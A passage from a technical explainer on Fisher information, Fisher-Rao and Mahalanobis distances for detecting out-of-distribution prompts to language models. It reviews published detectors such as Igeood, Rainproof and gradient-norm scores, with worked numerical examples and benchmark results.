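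where the average is over data $X$ from $p(x;\theta)$. The derivatives measure how sharply the probability of the data changes with the parameters. If they are usually large, a small change in $\theta$ soon becomes visible in the data. For the share $s$ of legal questions at the online shop, the Fisher information is $1/(s(1-s))$, which is 51 at a share of 2% but only 4 at 50%. That is why a rise from 2% to 4% is a longer step than a rise from 50% to 52%.

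The matrix is also the curvature of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_p[\log p(X)-\log q(X)]$. This is the average amount by which the true distribution $p$ gives the data a higher log-probability than $q$ does. It is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so it has a minimum at $p$ and its slope there is zero. For a small change $\delta$ in the parameters, only the curvature matters:

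$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+\delta})\approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G(\theta)\,\delta$$

where $G$ is the Fisher matrix. The second derivative of the divergence at $\delta=0$ is minus the average second derivative of $\log p$, and *Notes on Correlation Stress Tests* (2025) defines the Fisher metric in that form. The two definitions agree for smooth families.

A small step $\delta$ has length $\sqrt{\delta^\top G\,\delta}$, and the Fisher-Rao distance is the length of the shortest path $\gamma$ between two members of the family:

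$$d_{FR}(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\min_\gamma\int_0^1\sqrt{\gamma'(t)^\top\,G(\gamma(t))\,\gamma'(t)}\;dt$$

Because $G$ changes along the way, a straight line between the parameters may not be the shortest path. For a list of shares, such as the shares of prompts on each topic, the answer is simple. Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *IGEOOD*, derive it by placing the square roots of the shares on a sphere and measuring the arc between them:

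$$d_{FR}(p,q)=2\arccos\sum_k\sqrt{p_k\,q_k}$$

The recall raises the share of legal questions from 2% to 12%, which is a Fisher-Rao distance of 0.42. A rise from 50% to 60% is a distance of 0.20.

If the mix of ordinary topics stays the same, the recall has a length of 0.42 whether the analyst counts ordinary prompts as one category or ten. *The Fisher–Rao Distance between Multivariate Normal Distributions* (Pinele, Strapasson and Costa, 2020) describes a theorem by Chentsov that, for distributions over finitely many categories, the Fisher metric is the only smooth rule for the lengths of small steps that has this kind of invariance, up to a constant factor.

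Embeddings are vectors rather than category shares, so the analyst must first fit a member of a parametric family to each sample, usually a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The Fisher-Rao distance compares only these fitted distributions. Like the Fréchet distance, it is zero whenever the means and covariances match, even if the samples differ in other ways.

### The Mahalanobis distance as a special case

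For normal distributions, the squared length of a small step has one part for the mean and one for the covariance:

$$ds^2=d\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}d\mu+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\big[(\Sigma^{-1}d\Sigma)^2\big]$$

Suppose the analyst allows only normal distributions with one fixed covariance $\Sigma$. Then $d\Sigma=0$ and the second part vanishes. The first part uses the same matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ everywhere, so the shortest path is a straight line, with length

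$$d_\Sigma(\mu_1,\mu_2)=\sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance. To score a single prompt, the analyst replaces one of the means with the prompt's embedding, which treats the embedding as the mean of a normal distribution with the reference covariance.

Detectors for text still use this score. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for language models, computes one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts, with a shared covariance. It flags a prompt whose distance to the nearer mean exceeds a threshold. *TrustMix* (2026) uses a single mean and covariance for the embeddings of DistilBERT, a small language model.

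The Mahalanobis distance equals the Fisher-Rao distance only when the covariance stays fixed along the whole path. If the covariance can vary along the path, the path can be shorter, even when both endpoints have the same covariance. Pinele and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the Mahalanobis distance is 8.06 and the full Fisher-Rao distance is 5.01. The shorter path goes through wider distributions, where a change of mean is harder to detect and so adds less length.

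*A Simple Approximation Method for the Fisher–Rao Distance between Multivariate Normal Distributions* proves that, within the full family of normal distributions, the Fisher–Rao distance between two distributions with equal covariances is $\sqrt2\,\operatorname{arccosh}(1+D^2/4)$, where $D$ is their Mahalanobis distance. Because this formula increases with $D$, replacing one distance with the other would not change the ranking of prompts or the AUROC. Fisher–Rao can rank prompts differently only when the covariances differ or the analyst uses a more restricted family.

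### Moving the mean and changing the spread

In one dimension, the Fisher-Rao distance between normal distributions with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$ has a closed form:

$$d_{FR}=\sqrt2\,\operatorname{arccosh}\!\left(1+\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+2(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}{4\sigma_1\sigma_2}\right)$$

Because the Fisher-Rao formula has $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ in the denominator, the same change in mean or standard deviation produces a larger distance when the distributions are narrow. The Wasserstein-2 distance, $\sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}$, has no such denominator.

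| Change | Wasserstein-2 | Fisher-Rao | Mahalanobis between means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean from 0 to 1, $\sigma=1$ | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Mean from 0 to 1, $\sigma=0.1$ | 1 | 5.59 | 10 |
| $\sigma$ from 1 to 2, same mean | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |
| $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.2, same mean | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0 |

In the second row, the straight path has length 10. Along the shortest path, the standard deviation rises to about 0.37 at the midpoint and then falls, which reduces the length to 5.59.

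The Wasserstein distance suits an operator who wants to know how far the prompts have moved in meaning and trusts the encoder's distances to reflect that. Fisher-Rao is better for noticing any departure from a narrow routine, such as when a model has always received nearly identical requests from another program. If those requests begin to vary slightly, the Fisher-Rao distance may be large even though the Wasserstein distance is tiny. The Mahalanobis distance between means detects a change in the average embedding but misses a change in spread.

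Fisher-Rao is also the most sensitive of the three to a collapse in spread. If the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.01, the Fisher-Rao distance is 6.5, while the Wasserstein-2 distance is 0.99, less than if the standard deviation had doubled. An operator would want that alarm if a faulty program began sending the same prompt repeatedly. The courier strike, when every customer asked about delivery, would also narrow the distribution and could raise the same alarm.

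For the recall, suppose the analyst looks only at the direction that separates legal questions from ordinary ones, with the two groups a distance $D$ apart. If each group were a single point, the recall would move the mean from $0.02D$ to $0.12D$ and the standard deviation from $0.14D$ to $0.32D$. The Wasserstein-2 distance between the fitted normals is $0.21D$, as before, but the Fisher-Rao distance is 1.27 whatever the value of $D$, so a far more distant topic whose share rose by as much would give the same result. Real topics vary internally, however, and if each group had a standard deviation of $D/2$ in this direction, the Fisher-Rao distance would be only 0.27.

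### More than one dimension

Nielsen and Okamura (2026) confirm in *Group invariance of f-divergences and the Fisher-Rao distance* that no general closed form is known for the Fisher-Rao distance between normal distributions in two or more dimensions. The Wasserstein-2 distance between them does have a closed form. *Some notes on the Hellinger distance and various Fisher-Rao distances* (2025) attributes this difference to the fact that the shortest transport path between two normal distributions passes only through normal distributions.

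Some cases do have formulas. If the means are equal, the Fisher-Rao distance is

$$d_{FR}=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i(\log\lambda_i)^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_1^{-1}\Sigma_2$, that is, the ratios by which the variance has changed in each of $d$ directions. If both covariance matrices are diagonal, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated, the analyst can compute the one-dimensional distance for each coordinate, square them, add them up and take the root. This allows only paths through diagonal matrices, so it may exceed the full distance.

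For other cases the analyst can find the path numerically, but *A numerical approximation method for the Fisher-Rao distance between multivariate normal distributions* (2023) describes the standard procedure, geodesic shooting, as computationally demanding and unstable. Bounds require less computation. Pinele and colleagues describe a lower bound that combines the mean and covariance into one larger matrix and applies the equal-means formula to it. For the first two rows of the table, it gives 0.96 and 4.62, against true values of 0.98 and 5.59. They also give several upper bounds. In their two-dimensional tests, different upper bounds worked best for small and large shifts of the mean, so they suggest taking the smallest.

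Nielsen and Okamura show that the Fisher-Rao distance stays the same when an analyst applies the same invertible linear transformation to both samples. Multiplying a coordinate by ten in both samples changes a Wasserstein distance but not a Fisher-Rao distance. The analyst therefore doesn't have to choose how to scale the coordinates. But the distance also ignores the encoder's own scaling, so a direction in which reference prompts barely vary counts as much as the direction that separates the main topics.

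Like the transport distance, the Fisher-Rao distance between fitted distributions is above zero even without a shift. With 32 coordinates and 1,000 prompts per sample, chance differences alone produce a distance of about 1 if the data are normal, which is as large as the distance produced by doubling the standard deviation in one direction. The permutation test from the previous section still gives a valid alarm, but a modest shift in one direction would be hard to detect. With fewer prompts than coordinates, the distance is undefined because the fitted covariance has zero variance in some directions and therefore no inverse.

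### Estimating the covariance

The Mahalanobis distance requires inverting only one covariance matrix, but even that inverse is hard to estimate. A sample of $n$ prompts has variance in at most $n-1$ directions, and the usual workaround, the pseudoinverse, ignores the rest. With 60 prompts and 768 coordinates, it ignores at least 709 directions, so a prompt that is unusual only in those directions gets a normal score.

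Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much estimating the covariance from few examples harms detection on requests to automated assistants. They trained the language model RoBERTa to recognize each intent from five examples, then tested how well the Mahalanobis distance detected requests with unknown intents. On one dataset, ROSTD, the AUROC was 0.85 with a covariance estimated from the same 60 examples, and 0.99 with one estimated from about 30,000 examples and the same training procedure. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples. The embeddings were therefore good enough, and the covariance estimate was what limited detection.

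The simplest remedy is to keep only the diagonal of the matrix. Another is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}}=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma+\alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{d}\,I$$

Suppose the average variance is 1 and one direction has an estimated variance of 0.0001. Dividing by that estimate multiplies squared deviations in that direction by 10,000. With $\alpha=0.1$, the value Talur and colleagues used, the variance becomes about 0.1 and the multiplier about 10. Their AUROCs with five examples per intent were as follows:

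| Requests | Examples for the covariance | Plain estimate | Diagonal | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, merged into 3 intents | 15 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The diagonal estimate did almost as well as shrinkage, so the correlations between coordinates added little with so few examples. With 1,500 examples from CLINC150, the plain estimate and shrinkage both scored 0.96. A team with many thousands of reference prompts can estimate one shared covariance well enough, but would again have too little data if it fitted a separate covariance to each small topic. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) avoids estimating a covariance matrix by using halfspace-mass depth, which scores how centrally a point lies among the training data.

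In high dimensions, Mahalanobis distance can miss a prompt that is very unusual in only one direction, even if the covariance is known exactly. If embeddings with 768 coordinates were normal, the squared distance of an ordinary prompt would average 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. Lying five standard deviations out in one direction would raise a prompt's expected squared distance by only about 24. The score is much better at finding prompts that are slightly unusual in many directions.

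### When one normal distribution does not fit

A single normal distribution has one center, but the embeddings of varied prompts form many groups. Suppose half the reference embeddings lie near −1 on a line and half near +1. The fitted mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1. A new prompt at 0 is far from every reference prompt, but the detector ranks it as the most typical because its Mahalanobis distance is 0, while ordinary prompts have distances of about 1.

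*Rainproof* (2022) shows the same problem in translation models, whose inputs form several clusters when plotted. In text classification, detectors can reduce the problem by fitting one mean per class. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) reports that Mahalanobis distance beat all the other methods tested on three sets of intent queries, and attributes this to training on those intents, which made the embeddings of normal requests homogeneous. A general-purpose assistant has no list of intents. Its operator can cluster the reference prompts and use the distance to the nearest cluster mean, but must then choose the number of clusters.

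A batch monitor can also use clusters to avoid fitting normal distributions. The analyst calculates the share of each sample that falls in each cluster and applies the arccosine formula to the shares. If legal questions have their own cluster, the recall gives a distance of 0.42. With ten clusters and 1,000 prompts per sample, chance alone gives about 0.13. The courier strike, which replaces ten equal topics with one, gives 2.50, out of a maximum of $\pi$. This version can't detect changes within a cluster and doesn't account for how far apart the clusters are.

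### Igeood

Igeood is the best-known OOD detector built on Fisher-Rao distances. Gomes and colleagues designed it for neural network classifiers and tested it on images. It has one score for the classifier's outputs and another for its internal features.

The output score is based on the logits, the numbers that a classifier converts into class probabilities. Igeood divides them by a constant, the temperature, to adjust how confident the probabilities are. It also computes a typical output, or centroid, for each class from the training data. The score of a new input is the sum of the Fisher-Rao distances from its output to all the centroids, and a low sum suggests that the input is unusual. With ten classes and fully confident centroids, a fully confident output is at distance 0 from one centroid and $\pi$ from each of the other nine, for a total of 28.3. An output that gives every class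 a probability of 10% is at distance 2.50 from each centroid, for a total of 25.0.

With only two classes, the sum would be $\pi$ for every output, because all outputs lie on the arc between the two centroids. The score would therefore be useless for a classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, unless its centroids were less confident. The score also needs a fixed list of classes, though the same distance applies to a language model's next-token probabilities.

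The feature score fits a normal distribution to each class in each layer, with a diagonal covariance matrix that the classes share. Gomes and colleagues chose a diagonal matrix because the full ones were nearly non-invertible. They measured this with the condition number, which is high when small errors in a matrix cause large errors in its inverse. In the first layer they examined, it fell from 28 billion for the full matrix to about 1,000 for the diagonal one. In the last layer, it was very large for both. Individual coordinates also looked close to normal in the earlier layers, but less so in the last.

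A single input has no spread of its own, so Igeood gives it the same standard deviations as the reference data. If $z_j$ is the input's deviation in coordinate $j$, measured in standard deviations, its distance from a class is

$$\sqrt{\sum_j 2\operatorname{arccosh}^2\!\big(1+z_j^2/4\big)}$$

The score is the distance to the nearest class. Each term is close to $z_j^2$ for small deviations but grows much more slowly for large ones. For example, a diagonal Mahalanobis distance is 10 both for an input that is 10 standard deviations out in one coordinate and for an input that is 1 standard deviation out in each of 100 coordinates, whereas Igeood gives 5.59 to the first and 9.80 to the second. One extreme coordinate dominates Igeood's score less easily, but the Mahalanobis distance would be better for detecting a single strong signal.

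Gomes and colleagues tested three levels of access. In the black-box setting, the detector has access only to the logits. In the grey-box setting, it can also use the network's gradients to alter each image slightly in the direction that raises the score. This step has no direct equivalent for text, because words don't change by small amounts. In the white-box setting, the detector has access to every layer. The experiments used two network architectures, three image collections as normal data (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers in SVHN), and nine collections as OOD data. Gomes and colleagues used one of the nine for tuning in the black-box and grey-box settings.

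The main measure was the share of OOD images detected at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. With logits alone, Igeood detected 51.6% on average, compared with 51.1% for an energy score, 50.3% for ODIN (a method that also rescales the logits) and 44.9% for the highest class probability. In the grey-box setting, ODIN did slightly better on a few benchmarks.

The white-box results look much stronger, but they depend on what the detector knows about the shift.

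| Data used for tuning | Mahalanobis: share caught | Igeood: share caught | Mahalanobis: AUROC | Igeood: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images from the OOD collection under test | 81.1% | 92.9% | 0.948 | 0.985 |
| Normal images and altered copies of them | 77.0% | 79.5% | 0.928 | 0.934 |

Both methods used the 1,000 OOD images to set each layer's weight. Igeood also used them to estimate the mean and spread of the OOD features, so part of its large advantage in the first row comes from extra information about the shift. In the second row, Igeood caught more than Mahalanobis in only three of the six combinations of network and normal data. The second row is closer to the situation of an operator who doesn't know what the next shift will be.

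Gomes and colleagues left text for future work, and there appears to be no published test of the feature score on language model prompts. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto et al., 2024), by the same four researchers, combines 14 detection scores instead of relying on one. It cites a benchmark that found no clear winner among OOD detectors. The method converts each score to a p-value based on how many normal inputs score as low, then merges the p-values and corrects for the correlation between them. A prompt monitor could likewise use a Fisher-Rao score as one of several.

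### A curved metric on text

*Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (Konior, Quemy and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence on text, although its metric is not the Fisher metric and its task is not OOD detection. The study examines whether a curved geometry retains information that averaging the token vectors discards.

One method trains a small network to compress each token vector from the ninth layer of BERT from 768 coordinates to 64. For each token, a 64-by-64 matrix records how much the network stretches or squeezes each direction around it. The method represents a sentence by the average of its tokens' matrices, defined as the matrix with the smallest total squared distance to all of them. The distance between two matrices is $\sqrt2$ times the Fisher-Rao distance between normal distributions with equal means and those matrices as covariances.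 The averaging therefore uses Fisher-Rao geometry, but the matrices describe the small network rather than a distribution fitted to prompts.

A simple classifier then judged sentences using these representations. Replacing ordinary averaging with curved averaging raised its AUROC from 0.731 to 0.782 for whether a sentence is grammatical, from 0.646 to 0.685 for whether a commonsense claim is true, and from 0.591 to 0.632 for whether one text implies another. On a fourth dataset, built so that the wording does not reveal the label, the AUROC with curved averaging stayed at chance, as it should.

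When Konior and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random one, the AUROCs were still 0.760, 0.667 and 0.615, so more than half of each gain needed no training. The benefit came mostly from keeping a richer summary of the tokens than their average, and little of it can be due to a curved surface learned from the data. A monitor might benefit similarly from simpler summaries, such as the covariance of each prompt's token vectors, but the study did not test them. It covered one layer of one model. Curved averaging took roughly ten times as much arithmetic as ordinary averaging.

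## Fisher information from the model's outputs and gradients

The distances so far compare embeddings, which describe a prompt but not how the model handles it. A monitor can also score the model's response, using either the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens or the gradient, which shows how training on the prompt would change the model's parameters. In both cases, Fisher information provides a scale for judging whether a value is large.

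### Distance between next-token predictions

At each step of an answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The arccosine formula for the Fisher-Rao distance between topic shares also applies to these probabilities, so the analyst doesn't have to fit a normal distribution first.

In *Rainproof*, a study of OOD detection for text generators, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo divide this distance by $\pi$:

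$$\mathrm{FR}(p,q)=\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

The result is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that have no token in common.

Their simpler detector needs no reference prompts. It measures how far each prediction is from the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, and averages these distances over the steps of the answer. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the prediction (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.15, and the more confident (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) scores 0.56. An answer made up of these two predictions scores 0.35.

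With a vocabulary of realistic size, most predictions score close to the maximum. If there are 50,000 tokens, a prediction that puts all its probability on one token scores 0.997, and one that splits it evenly among ten tokens scores 0.991. An even split among a thousand tokens scores 0.91, so a few very flat predictions can dominate the average.

The paper doesn't make clear whether high or low scores are anomalous. Its written rule flags a prompt when the score is above a threshold, which treats confident predictions as more suspicious than flat ones. This could be right, because a Spanish-to-English translation model often copied Catalan sentences unchanged, and copying may produce very confident predictions. But the paper also describes the score as the model's average uncertainty, which would make flat predictions the suspicious ones. It also defines AUROC as the probability that a normal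 input scores higher than an OOD one, which implies that low scores are anomalous.

The results also suggest that the experiments treated flat predictions as anomalous. On normal sentences, BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a human translation, had a correlation of 0.28 with the translation's likelihood and −0.28 with the Fisher-Rao score. If a high score meant confident predictions, the two correlations would probably have the same sign. An operator should therefore check on known examples whether high or low scores indicate anomalies, because reversing the direction would turn an AUROC of 0.93 into 0.07.

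### Distance to the nearest reference answer

The distance to uniform doesn't depend on which tokens have high probability, so a confident answer about returning a coat scores the same as an equally confident answer about child custody. The other version of the detector keeps this information by comparing each answer with answers to reference prompts.

Before deployment, the operator runs the reference prompts through the model, averages its next-token predictions over the steps of each answer, and stores the averages. Each average gives the expected frequency of every token in that answer. A new prompt's score is the Fisher-Rao distance from its own average to the nearest stored one, so a high score means an unusual answer.

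For example, an answer with the predictions (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01) has the average (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01). If the stored averages are (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4), the distances are 0.22 and 0.61, and the score is the smaller of the two, 0.22. The score does not depend on the order of the tokens.

In the experiments, storing more than about 1,200 reference answers brought little benefit. The nearest reference prompt can also help interpret a score. For example, the closest match to a Catalan sentence meaning "Australia isn't Austria" was a Spanish one meaning "Life isn't easy", which has a similar structure.

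Both versions can miss an odd prompt that receives an ordinary answer. If the shop's model refuses off-topic requests with a standard sentence, and the reference answers include such refusals, its reply to the custody request will look normal.

Darrin and colleagues also replaced the Fisher-Rao distance with the Rényi divergence:

$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\,q_i^{1-\alpha}$$

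With $\alpha=0.5$, the Rényi divergence is $-2\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$, which depends on the same sum as the Fisher-Rao distance, so both measures pick the same nearest reference answer and rank new prompts in the same order. Rényi divergence can do better in this version only because the analyst can change $\alpha$. Values near 0 worked best, which the study attributes to the extra weight they give to unlikely tokens. An operator without examples of the shift would have no direct way to tune $\alpha$.

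### Results on translation and dialogue

The study introduced a benchmark called LOFTER and tested these scores on it. LOFTER's language shifts include giving Catalan or Portuguese to a model that translates Spanish, and Afrikaans to one that translates Dutch. Its domain shifts replace the usual sentences with medical or parliamentary texts in the same language. For dialogue, the normal data came from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations with a practical goal, such as booking a hotel. The shifted data included phone calls, meetings and scripted scenes.

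The table gives each score's average AUROC, with the FPR@95 in brackets. The energy score measures the overall size of the logits. The Mahalanobis distance uses the translation model's internal embedding of the input.

| Score | Language shifts | Domain shifts | Dialogue shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher-Rao to uniform | 0.93 (28%) | 0.81 (67%) | 0.76 (68%) |
| Rényi to uniform | 0.95 (25%) | 0.85 (62%) | 0.79 (64%) |
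| Fisher-Rao to nearest reference | 0.88 (35%) | 0.81 (69%) | 0.76 (75%) |
| Rényi to nearest reference | 0.88 (34%) | 0.86 (50%) | 0.86 (52%) |
| Mahalanobis | 0.92 (26%) | 0.78 (59%) | 0.84 (55%) |
| Energy | 0.89 (44%) | 0.79 (78%) | 0.65 (76%) |
| Likelihood | 0.78 (79%) | 0.73 (88%) | 0.65 (95%) |

Fisher-Rao never beat Rényi. On dialogue, which is closest to the shop's prompts, it also did worse than Mahalanobis. Catching 95% of the shifted conversations with Fisher-Rao would have meant rejecting about 70% of the normal ones.

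The language averages include some easy cases. The Fisher-Rao distance to uniform separated French from Spanish perfectly, but its AUROC for Afrikaans and Dutch was 0.83, slightly below the 0.84 of both energy and likelihood. The reported Mahalanobis average of 0.92 is doubtful because the detailed results for the six language shifts average 0.81. The other scores' detailed results roughly match their reported averages.

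Most of these translation models handle only one pair of languages. The method did much worse on BLOOMZ, a multilingual instruction-following model that is more like the models most operators deploy. German was the OOD language because the model's developers had not specifically trained it on German. The Fisher-Rao distance to uniform had an AUROC close to chance, at 0.50 in the main results and 0.57 in the appendix. The distance to the nearest reference answer reached 0.70, compared with 0.66 for Mahalanobis.

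Darrin and colleagues also gave NLLB, a translation model that covers many languages, sentences in a different language from the one it had been told to expect. Likelihood detected the mismatch best, with an AUROC of 0.80, while the two Fisher-Rao scores had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.54. Both models are now old, and no one appears to have tested these scores on prompts to a recent language model.

### Filters that discard good answers

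An operator might use such a score to withhold the model's answer to an OOD prompt. Darrin and colleagues tested whether this helps by setting each threshold so that about 80% of normal sentences passed, then measuring the quality of the remaining translations.

Filtering can lower average translation quality, as it did for Spanish medical texts. The model translated these texts almost as well as ordinary sentences, with a BLEU of 59.4 compared with 59.6. The nearest-reference Fisher-Rao filter mostly removed texts that the model handled well, so the average for the remaining medical texts was 44.5. Across the four domain shifts, the filter removed 63% of the shifted texts, and the average BLEU fell from 43.3 before filtering to 37.4 after.

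Filtering by distance to uniform removed only 23% of the shifted texts in those cases, but it raised the average for the rest to 46.8. Both filters improved the average under language shifts, where it was only 18.3 without filtering. Removing unfamiliar inputs was therefore more useful when the model handled them badly.

A detector's AUROC was a poor predictor of its value as a filter. Likelihood was among the weakest detectors of translation shifts, but it produced the largest gain in average BLEU over normal and shifted texts together, at 7.2 points. The Fisher-Rao distance to uniform raised the average by 6.7 points, the nearest-reference version by 2.8 and Mahalanobis by 2.2. However, the threshold used for these gains also rejects a fifth of normal inputs, so a deployed system would withhold its answers to them.

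### Why gradient size is a Fisher quantity

The gradient of an input's log-likelihood, $s(x)=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)$, contains one derivative for each of the model's parameters $\theta$. Training reduces the average gradient on familiar data to nearly zero, but individual examples still have nonzero gradients. An unfamiliar input should have a larger gradient, because training on it would change the parameters more.

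The Fisher matrix $G$ is the average of the products of these derivatives, so its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) is the average squared length of the gradient:

$$\operatorname{tr}G=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s(X)\rVert^2$$

The squared gradient norm of one input is therefore a single draw of a quantity whose average over the model's own distribution is the trace of $G$. But parameters with large typical gradients can dominate it. The score statistic, which the statistician C. R. Rao introduced in 1948, corrects for this:

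$$s(x)^\top G^{-1}s(x)$$

For data from the model's distribution, its average equals the number of parameters.

The squared Mahalanobis distance is a special case of the score statistic. If the model is a normal distribution with a fixed covariance $\Sigma$ and only its mean $\mu$ can change, then $s(x)=\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$ and $G=\Sigma^{-1}$, so the score statistic is $(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$.

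Suppose the embeddings have two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and a prompt lies one standard deviation from the mean in each. The derivatives are 1 and 10, so the second coordinate contributes 100 times as much as the first to the plain squared norm, but each contributes 1 to the score statistic.

### Layer-by-layer gradient norms

Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) tried to apply this correction to neural networks in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*. They could not use the full Fisher matrix, which would take up about 7,700 terabytes for one of their image models, with about 44 million parameters.

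They examined small parts of the matrix instead. Within a layer, the diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the off-diagonal ones, so they approximated each layer's part by a multiple of the identity matrix. This approximation is crude because the off-diagonal entries far outnumber the diagonal ones and can matter together. It reduces a layer's score statistic to the squared norm of that layer's gradient, up to a constant factor.

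The method then has three steps:

1. For each item in a held-out set of normal data, compute the gradient of the log-likelihood and record its squared norm $f_j$ in every layer $j$.
2. Take logarithms and find the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each layer.
3. Score a new input by how far its logarithms lie from those means:

$$S(x)=\sum_j\frac{(\log f_j(x)-\mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}+\text{constant}$$

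This ranks inputs exactly as a diagonal Mahalanobis distance on the logarithms would. It also treats unusually small gradients as suspicious.

Measuring each layer separately matters because gradients differ in size between layers by orders of magnitude. Suppose the squared gradient norm is usually 1,000,000 in one layer and 0.01 in another. If the smaller one rises tenfold, the total barely changes, but the natural logarithm of the smaller one rises by 2.3. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, the rise is 4.6 standard deviations.

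Dauncey and colleagues trained a model on each of five image collections and tested whether the method could detect images from the other four. They compared it with typicality, which measures how far an input's log-likelihood lies from its usual value. With Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, the gradient method did better in 17 of the 20 pairings, with an average AUROC of 0.85 against 0.73 for typicality. With diffusion models, each method did better in ten pairings, and the gradient method averaged 0.73 against 0.70 for typicality. Scoring five images together raised the Glow averages to 0.97 for the gradient method and 0.85 for typicality, but all five images came from the same collection, whereas a batch of real prompts would usually mix shifted and normal ones.

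The gradient method's performance depended heavily on the training data. For single images, its AUROC averaged 0.97 with Glow models trained on house numbers but 0.63 with those trained on ImageNet32, a much more varied collection. With the ImageNet32 models, its AUROC for detecting faces was only 0.30, so it usually ranked faces as more normal than ImageNet32 images. Dauncey and colleagues question whether a model trained on such varied images should reject other natural images at all.

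The same doubt applies to a general-purpose language model. Its training text probably included many legal documents, so a custody request might produce an ordinary gradient even though no customer of the shop had ever sent such a request. Fitting the means and standard deviations on the shop's own prompts would help only if the gradients of legal requests differ from those of shopping questions.

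One argument for using gradients also doesn't apply to text. The likelihood of an image depends on how software encodes its colors. For 20 photographs, switching from one color system to another changed the log-likelihood by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per color value. The gradient with respect to the model's parameters stays the same, because this change doesn't depend on them. The likelihood of a prompt doesn't have this problem, because relabeling the discrete tokens of a text leaves their probabilities unchanged.

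Prompts vary in length, which makes their gradient norms hard to compare. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the gradients of successive tokens are uncorrelated, and the expected squared norm for a whole prompt grows in proportion to its length. A 200-token question would have about ten times the squared norm of a 20-token one. Averaging the gradients over tokens reverses the effect, so longer prompts have smaller norms. An operator would therefore have to compare prompts of similar length.

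Dauncey and colleagues used only images and name large language models as a gap for later work.

### Feature size times output uncertainty

For a classifier, the gradient score can be much simpler. Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, found that OOD inputs tend to have a larger Fisher trace. They also showed that the trace combines two familiar indicators of OOD inputs, the size of an input's features and the uncertainty of the output.

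The result follows from looking only at the weights of the last layer. That layer multiplies the feature vector $f$ by a weight matrix to get the logits, which become the class probabilities $p$. If the label is class $y$, the gradient of its log-probability is the product of $f$ and the vector $e_y-p$, where $e_y$ has a 1 for class $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The squared norm is $\lVert f\rVert^2\,\lVert e_y-p\rVert^2$. Averaging over the classes with the model's own probabilities gives

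$$\operatorname{tr}G_x=\lVert f\rVert^2\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

Because this average uses the model's probabilities, the score doesn't require the correct label. The term in brackets is the probability that two random draws from $p$ give different classes. It is 0.06 for the prediction (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and 0.70 for (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). If the feature vector has norm 10, the traces are about 6 and 70, so flat predictions get higher scores and count as more suspicious.

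Whether a large or a small gradient suggests a shift depends on which gradient the analyst uses. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, by Huang, Geng and Li, proposed GradNorm, an earlier score for classifiers. GradNorm uses the gradient of the divergence between the output and a uniform distribution. This gradient is large when the output is confident, so a small one suggests a shift.

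A weakness of the product is that a very small value of one factor can keep the score low even when the other is large. If a classifier gives an unfamiliar image a probability of 0.9999 for one class, the uncertainty term is only about 0.0002. Doubling the length of the features multiplies the score by four, but it remains close to zero. This matters because neural networks are often overconfident on OOD inputs.

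Nguyen and colleagues therefore developed a version that adds the signals. According to Papernotes, a site with automated summaries of research papers, the three terms are the uncertainty of the output, the size of the features in directions that separate the known classes, and their size in the remaining directions. Each term is weighted to have the same variance on normal data.

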